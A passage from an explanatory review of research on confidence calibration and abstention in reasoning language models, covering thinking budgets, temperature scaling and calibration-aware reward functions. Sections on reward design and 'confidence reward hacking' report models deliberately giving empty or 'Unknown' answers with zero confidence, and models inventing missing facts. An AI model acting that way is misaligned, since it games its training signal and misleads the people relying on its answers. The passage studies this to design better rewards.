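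The model guessed how confident experts were in a statement but never stated how confident it was in its own guess, so the experiment did not measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that gets 45% of the labels right and states 45% confidence in each guess is perfectly calibrated, even if all its wrong guesses are too high. The experiment shows that some thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash overrate the strength of scientific evidence, but not that thinking made it worse at judging its own answers.

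Web search helped far more than thinking, raising accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models lack information more than they lack reasoning ability. However, the IPCC prints each label right after its sentence, so a search could have returned the label itself. The paper reports no check for this.

### Stated confidence at three levels of effort

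In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. They varied the amount of thinking for two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3-mini has low, medium and high effort settings, and the researchers gave Claude token budgets that they estimated to be equivalent. The questions came from five benchmarks, four of them multiple-choice.

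In their abstract, Mei and colleagues state that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". But averaged over the two models and all the benchmarks, ECE improved with more thinking, as did accuracy. The direction depended on the questions:

- On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points.
- On StrategyQA, which tests implicit multi-step reasoning, neither changed much.
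- On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. Both models' confidence in their wrong answers therefore rose somewhat.

In these results, extra thinking seems to have raised confidence by a similar amount whether or not it improved accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the change in its ECE is the change in its average confidence minus the change in its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on GPQA rose by about 5 points, since accuracy rose by 10.8 and ECE fell by 5.5. On the questions the models never got right, confidence rose by 4.5 points on average. The GPQA estimate is rough, but a similar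 rise in confidence in both cases would explain why ECE fell on GPQA and rose on SimpleQA.

A uniform rise in confidence would not change how the answers rank by confidence, so it would not harm a user who sets the threshold on labelled data. Mei and colleagues measured ECE but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the ranking changed. At higher effort, more answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 95%, and a smaller share of those answers were right. A user who kept a fixed threshold of 90% would probably have accepted more errors.

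The models also followed the required answer format less often at higher effort, especially on GPQA, so results for the three effort levels don't cover exactly the same set of answers.

### Can a model correct its confidence by checking its reasoning?

Mei and colleagues also tested whether having a model review its earlier reasoning would help. In a new session, they gave the same model the question, its reasoning and its answer, and asked it to state its confidence that the answer was right, without changing the answer. They tried three prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to find flaws in the reasoning, and one that did the same but hid the confidence the model had originally stated.

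The test used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. On average across the models, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse. Both flaw-finding prompts improved it, except on StrategyQA, where the one with the hidden confidence made it slightly worse. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and was largest on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

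A GPQA chemistry question that all three models got wrong illustrates the difference. o3-mini's confidence started at 95% and stayed there with the neutral prompt. It fell to 75% when the prompt told it to look for flaws, and to 80% when it also couldn't see its earlier confidence. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% with all three prompts.

It's not clear that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 detected their errors. All the models got less than 40% of SimpleQA right, so any prompt that makes an overconfident model more cautious will improve ECE there, even if it lowers confidence in right answers just as much. Calibration got slightly worse on StrategyQA, where the models were usually right, which fits this explanation. AUROC would have shown whether confidence fell more for the wrong answers. Models that hide their chains of thought also had to write out their reasoning for the test, so they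 may have checked a summary rather than the original chain.

### Token probabilities at every budget

The largest and cleanest experiment of this kind used token probabilities instead of stated confidence. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) studied Qwen models that can either answer directly or think first. Each question had 2 to 16 lettered options, and the confidence score was the probability of the most likely letter.

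For each question, the researchers sampled one chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens. They cut it off at several token budgets, added the sentence that Qwen models use to end their thinking early, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. This shows what the model would have answered at each budget. Every budget uses the same questions and chains, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the trend.

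The test set had 8,359 questions, including customer messages to classify, public reasoning benchmarks, chess puzzles, and computer-generated problems such as date arithmetic. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy barely changed over the first 256 tokens and then rose quickly:

| Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% |
| 256 | 62.7% |
| 512 | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 81.4% |
| Whole chain (up to 4,096) | 82.7% |

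Thinking helped most on the group of generated problems and chess puzzles, where accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.5%. Accuracy on routine classification rose only from 77.6% to 80.8%.

The raw probabilities were overconfident, so Ding and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had recommended for image classifiers in 2017. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before this conversion. For $K$ options with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the corrected probability of option $k$ is:

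$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. To find the best $T$, one minimises the average of $-\log p$ over labelled examples, where $p$ is the corrected probability of the right option. This measure penalises confident errors heavily.

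Ding and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each thinking budget, using 5,582 labelled questions outside the test set. For Qwen3.5-27B, the fitted temperature rose from 1.61 with no thinking to 4.07 with the whole chain. It also rose for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B (from 1.61 to 3.78) and the newer Qwen3.8-27B (from 1.68 to 5.31).

The next table shows why one temperature can't work for every budget, using the lowest and highest temperatures for Qwen3.5-27B on a question with two options.

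| Raw probability | Corrected with T = 1.61 | Corrected with T = 4.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 85% |

Suppose a developer fits the temperature on direct answers and later lets the model think at length. An answer with a raw probability of 99.9% would get a confidence of 99%, although the temperature fitted to full chains would give it 85%. Using the full-chain temperature on direct answers would make them look far too uncertain. A 90% threshold would accept too many answers in the first case and too few in the second. Ding and colleagues therefore advise refitting the temperature whenever the thinking budget changes, and using labelled examples from the same domain.

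With a separate temperature for each thinking budget, Qwen3.5-27B's ECE stayed between 0.017 and 0.036. Its probabilities could therefore still be calibrated after longer thinking, but the extra thinking did not clearly improve their calibration. The temperature correction worked less well for Qwen3.8-27B, whose ECE rose from 0.029 with no thinking to 0.058 with the whole chain.

The rising temperature shows that the logits became more extreme than the improvement in the answers justified, probably because, as Damani and colleagues described, a model has typically committed to an answer by the end of its chain of thought. The uncorrected ECE did not necessarily rise, though. After full thinking, Qwen3.5-27B was right 82.7% of the time, so its average confidence can't have exceeded its accuracy by more than 17.3 points. Before thinking, the gap could have been as large as 38.2 points.

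Ding and colleagues tested a rule that stops the thinking once the model's corrected probability passes a threshold. It reached 81.6% accuracy with 72% of the tokens that full thinking used. A rule that always let the model finish once it had started thinking needed 81% of the tokens for the same accuracy. Confidence partway through a chain must therefore carry some information about which answers are already good enough.

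The experiment covers only Qwen models and questions with fixed options, and the researchers sampled one chain per question. About a fifth of Qwen3.5-27B's chains hit the 4,096-token limit, so the results don't show what happens with much longer thinking.

### A study of "calibration drift"

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse. They attribute the decline to "hypothesis lock-in", in which a model settles on an answer early and then writes only what supports it. As the argument gets longer and more consistent, the model becomes more confident, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

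One study tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, on 47 trick questions. Four prompts asked for no reasoning, a brief chain of thought, a step-by-step solution, or a full exploration of several approaches. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was tested only without reasoning. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence. Uncertain models may be more likely to give vague responses, so excluding those could make the models look more overconfident than they are.

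The reported ECE also has a serious problem. ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported ECE is smaller than the overall gap at every level. The table includes the average confidence that the reported figures imply.

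| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overall gap (lowest possible ECE) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

If the accuracy and confidence figures are right, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning and least overconfident with the most reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3. This is nearly the opposite of the claim in the paper's title. The reported ECE also doesn't follow the proposed pattern, since it was worst with light reasoning and best with heavy reasoning.

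Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a stopping rule, CABStop, but did not test it. At regular intervals, the model states its current answer and its confidence. It then generates several independent continuations from the same point, such as five. The rule estimates accuracy as the share of continuations that agree with the current answer. If stated confidence exceeds this estimate by more than a set margin, such as 0.10, the model stops and gives its answer.

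Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the rule would fail when all the continuations agree on a wrong answer. It also stops when the model has become overconfident, and passes on the inflated confidence. A model that is overconfident from the start might stop at the first check and lose most of the benefit of reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 28 points when it reasoned at length, so the loss could be large. It would probably be better to let the model finish and report the share of agreeing answers as its confidence.

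### Ranges for unknown quantities

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that extra effort may not help. Bayesian elicitation means getting an expert to estimate an unknown quantity and say how uncertain the estimate is. The researchers asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give a best estimate and a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value.

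The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort. For the reasoning models combined, this rate did not differ significantly between low, medium and high effort (p = 0.25). The ranges got wider relative to the estimates at higher effort, but not by enough to change the rate significantly. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

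This study is much larger than Hiremath and Hiremath's, but it is also missing answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, because it used up its 2,000 tokens on thinking, but it answered every question at high effort. Gemini 3 Pro's share of invalid answers fell from 21.5% to zero. The questions these models answered at low effort were probably easier, which could hide a benefit from thinking longer. GPT-5.2's rate of invalid answers changed less, and its median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort.

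Hobor and colleagues then used labelled examples to work out how much wider the ranges needed to be. After this correction, most sets of ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. By the paper's formula, the new ranges were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. (The researchers give a factor of 2 to 5, but that compares half of the new range with the whole of the old one.)

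Web search made the estimates worse in a small follow-up test with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. The models had to estimate statistics that the researchers had computed from raw data and that did not appear in published sources. This makes it more plausible that search worked so well on the IPCC statements because the models found the labels themselves.

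### Why do these results seem to conflict with comparisons between models?

Reasoning models are usually better calibrated than non-reasoning models from the same family. Studies that compare models and studies that vary one model's thinking time conflict less than their headline results suggest. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models had a much lower ECE than chat models on competition maths and science, but that smaller distilled models were worse calibrated on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues found the same split when they increased one model's reasoning effort. In both studies, ECE mostly fell where reasoning raised accuracy and rose where it did not. Whether reasoning raises accuracy is the best-supported explanation for the split, and it also fits Llama-3.1-8B's results on the trick questions.

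Longer thinking can even reduce accuracy. Benton, Perez and aryopg (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, they told the model that someone has an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant 61% probability about their varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer. The researchers did not report confidence, but a model whose confidence stayed the same would have become more overconfident.

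The effect of more thinking also depends on how much the model was already doing, and most of the benefit may come early. Comparisons between models mostly compare a reasoning model with one that was never trained to reason at length, while studies of effort often compare a lot of thinking with even more. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, a few hundred tokens of reasoning greatly improved AUROC, whereas GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench did not improve from standard to high effort. Yoon and colleagues also found no reliable gain when they made reasoning models continue past the natural end of their chains. The number of tokens needed varies with the task, however, since Qwen3.5-27B gained most of its accuracy between 256 and 2,048 tokens.

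Some of the remaining conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues' result is about experts' confidence, so it doesn't contradict findings about models' confidence in their own answers. Hobor and colleagues' ranges express the models' own uncertainty, but a model could choose the width of a range badly and still judge well whether a short answer is right.

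The source of the confidence score probably matters too. Token probabilities are close to 1 once the model has reached a conclusion, but stated confidence can still reflect doubts in the reasoning, as it did in Podolak and Verma's experiment. The rising temperatures in Ding and colleagues' experiment are therefore weak evidence about stated confidence. But the source of the score can't be the whole explanation, because stated confidence still rose in Mei and colleagues' experiment on questions the models kept getting wrong. A proper test would measure both scores on the same reasoning chains at several reasoning budgets.

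Some of the conflict could also come from relying on ECE, which can get worse when confidence rises uniformly, even if ranking answers by confidence works as well as before. There is little direct evidence on ranking beyond the first few hundred tokens, because the studies of longer thinking mainly reported ECE, average confidence or the accuracy of ranges.

Each study used the same questions at every budget, so these trends can't be mainly because hard questions tend to draw longer chains. The answered questions can still differ in difficulty between budgets when a model answers more of them at one budget than at another, as in Hobor and colleagues' study.

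The data don't support lock-in as a general account of what models do when they think. Thinking corrected 1,971 of the 3,160 wrong answers Qwen3.5-27B gave when it answered directly, and turned 260 right answers into wrong ones. The model therefore changed its answer on at least 27% of all questions. Accuracy kept rising well past 512 tokens, so the model often did not settle on its final answer until late in the chain.

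Lock-in may still happen on questions where thinking doesn't help. Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more confident on questions they never got right, which could be due to lock-in or to a general tendency to sound surer after more thinking. To tell these apart, researchers could record the answer and the confidence at many points in each reasoning chain. If lock-in is the cause, confidence should keep rising after the answer stops changing, and rise about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

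## Does training to reason teach models to guess, and can training correct it?

Standard reasoning training seems to make models guess more, and a different reward can correct much of this. Reasoning models attempt more unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were trained from. Rewarding models for accurate stated confidence as well as correct answers sharply reduces ECE with little loss of accuracy. It less reliably improves how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they remain overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question.

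### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Standard reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing gets an average reward of $p$, which is more than 0 even when $p$ is 1%. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour with higher reward more frequent, so the model learns to always give an answer.

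If abstaining earns a reward of $a$, the model does best to answer only when $p$ is above $a$. A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Adam Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above $t$, so the scheme rewards the model for following Chow's rule. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

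The right-or-wrong reward also gives a model no incentive to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, since a right answer earns 1 whether the model states 30% or 100%. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA. Its Brier score on that dataset was then 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is the score a model would get by stating 100% every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

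Damani and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When they trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B the same way, ECE on other datasets barely changed.

Short reasoning is one likely reason this result differs from the finding that reasoning models are usually better calibrated. The trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room for the exploring and backtracking that Yoon and colleagues credit for better calibration. A correctness reward may improve calibration indirectly if it leads to long chains of reasoning that express doubt, but it does not ensure this.

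### Do reasoning models answer unanswerable questions?

Guessing is easiest to detect when a question has no right answer. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, and others rest on false premises or have no known answer. The researchers also adapted three maths and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question.

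A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, their strongest subjects, where they often invented information missing from the questions.

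The researchers also cut off s1.1's thinking at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. It got more of the answerable questions right with more thinking, but its abstention recall did not improve on one set of maths word problems (GSM8K-Abstain) and got worse on another (UMWP). R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while the results for o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

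Both reasoning models in these comparisons learned by imitating written chains of thought, so the comparisons don't show that the reward is the cause. The Tülu 3 models allow a closer test because each stage of their training has a public checkpoint. Their abstention recall fell after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned from example responses. The researchers suggest that few of those examples lacked necessary information. The reward is therefore probably one of several causes.

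The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. This may explain how a model can be better calibrated and yet abstain less. Its uncertainty may affect the confidence it states when asked without leading it to abstain unprompted. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model, so part of the problem may be that models don't treat abstaining as an acceptable answer.

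### Can models tell that a question is unanswerable?

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models often detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer anyway. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if the information was insufficient, but abstention rates ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. Otherwise, the models either made up the missing information or kept repeating their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

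The researchers then interrupted the failed chains at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that had gone round in circles, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. Since a model might do this by chance, they also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But that request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so the explanations only show that models can find the flaw when told there is one.

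Liu and colleagues found better evidence by training linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. For most models, the probes were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning chain. They then used the hidden states to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems from the same dataset fell by at most 2.5 points. Much of the failure to abstain therefore seems to occur because models don't act on information they already have.

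### Rewarding models that stop when information is missing

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained models to act on this information sooner. They first compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. The reasoning models typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their chains but kept reasoning. In a separate test, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they abstained more accurately than any reasoning model.

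The new reward penalises reasoning that continues after this point. If a chain has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to note that something is missing, the reward is:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{correct} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains earns about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and about 0.63 if it goes on to sentence 40.

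Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They compared the new reward with one for correctness alone and one that subtracts a penalty for length:

| | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
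| Correctness and efficient reasoning | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

The abstract gives an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, while the results section gives a gain in recall of 0.175. But all three rewards improved abstention, including the one for correctness alone. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on them counted as correct, so much of the gain could come from including such questions in training. The clearest benefit of the efficiency term is that it roughly halves the length of the reasoning chains without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes.

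When a model lacks a fact, it can sometimes help more by asking for it or explaining how the answer depends on it than by abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward that ranks asking first, a conditional answer second and abstaining third.

All these methods need labels that show which questions are unanswerable. A hard question with a known answer has no such label, because whether a model should abstain depends on how likely that model is to get it right.

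### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues therefore have the model state its confidence $q$ after its answer, and include that number in the reward. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is:

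$$E[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so for a given answer the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating its true chance of being right. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gets the most reward by picking the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

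The squared error is a "proper" scoring rule because it rewards honest confidence. Not every proper scoring rule works here, because a model can also get a good score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under five reward functions, with this case in the first column.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
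|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Minus squared error only | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness minus log-loss | 0 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 |

If training rewards only a low squared error, a model scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt it is not certain of. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

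Log-loss is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus of $\lambda$. As $p$ rises, the expected reward for honest confidence changes at this rate:

$$\lambda - \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When $p$ is close to zero, the logarithm is larger in magnitude than any fixed bonus, so a slightly better chance of being right lowers the reward. A larger bonus narrows the range where this happens but can't eliminate it. With the squared error and a bonus of 1, the reward changes with $p$ at a rate of $2p$, which is never negative.

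Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With log-loss, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time. With squared error, it kept predicting the draw and reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version did not collapse into giving invalid answers and was only slightly worse than RLCR.

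### How well does RLCR work?

The main experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets of other kinds, including maths, science and factual questions. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training and a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

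| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its AUROC was slightly below the 0.72 from the average probability of the answer's tokens, so its confidence was not the best available score for deciding when to abstain on familiar questions. Its advantage was clearer on the other datasets, where token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60. But its ECE on those datasets was still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted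 each other.

Results were similar after training on maths. ECE on maths was 0.26 with correctness-only training and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same. The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and its AUROC was higher than RLCR's (0.78 against 0.67). A variant of RLCR that first learned from 500 written analyses of uncertainty also reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The variant had learned to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field, and adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

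RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt. Its prompt asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before it states a confidence. The reward matters more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to train a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset, the model listed more correct diagnoses, but its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

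### Models that game the confidence reward

Damani and colleagues saw the log-loss loophole only in their guessing game. Tan and colleagues found that models also exploit such loopholes on ordinary questions, and they call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking". They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on maths problems and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy after training.

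| Reward | Big-Math, easy | Big-Math, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% | 32% | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 95% | 31% | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 95% | 32% | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness minus log-loss | 94% | 27% | 20% | 2% | 0% |

If the squared-error penalty is doubled, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With log-loss, the threshold is about 65%. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the harder questions, as expected if the models were choosing which questions to fail. Some models gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

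Giving up below a break-even point resembles abstaining, which a cautious user might want. But on DeepMath the model gave up on every problem, including easy ones it could have learned to solve about half the time. A model that stops trying also produces no answers that would show whether it has improved.

Tan and colleagues describe a family of rewards that are safe in theory. Some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, others do the opposite, and RLCR is in the middle. The trained models' biases mostly matched the design of the reward. However, rewards that were safe in theory did not always preserve accuracy. With the reward that penalised overconfidence most, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% with a reward for correctness alone.

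### Why ranking improves less than ECE

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the benchmark MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

This happens because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does. Before training, fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. A model that almost never states 30% rarely gets the reward that would teach it when 30% is right. Damani and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Their Qwen2.5-7B used the whole confidence range after RLCR and reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, whereas Qwen3-8B reached only 0.58. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*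 (2026) also found that stated confidence clusters on a few values after such training.

The researchers propose a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. They balance the examples so that the model trains on every level of confidence. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, the added training improved calibration and ranking and left accuracy about the same.

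In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) instead have the model state a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward is the same as in RLCR, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the gap between the two confidence values when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table shows the results after training on maths.

| | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
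|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC did at least as well as RLCR on every measure, but its lower ECE may not come from insight into the reasoning. When Lee and Lee tested the two penalties separately on Qwen2.5-7B, only the penalty for wrong answers lowered ECE on other subjects. The combined reward also no longer favours honest confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time earns the most by stating 40% confidence. This understatement alone could lower the ECE of an overconfident model. Qwen3-8B's higher AUROC is better evidence that the second number helps.

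### Training models to abstain directly

Training can also reward abstaining directly, without a confidence score, by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often fails with standard reinforcement learning. In a maze task with an easy exit that counted as abstaining, a small network learned to take the exit every time when the reward for it was 0.3 or more, and almost never when it was 0.1. A model that nearly always abstains makes few attempts, so it gets almost no signal that trying could bring a higher reward.

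Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises a weighted sum of two logarithms:

$$(1-a)\,\ln P(\text{right}) + a\,\ln\bigl(1 - P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

A higher $a$ makes the model more cautious. The first logarithm falls steeply as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to try. On AIME, the most cautious setting cut the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the share answered correctly fell by only 3.1 points.

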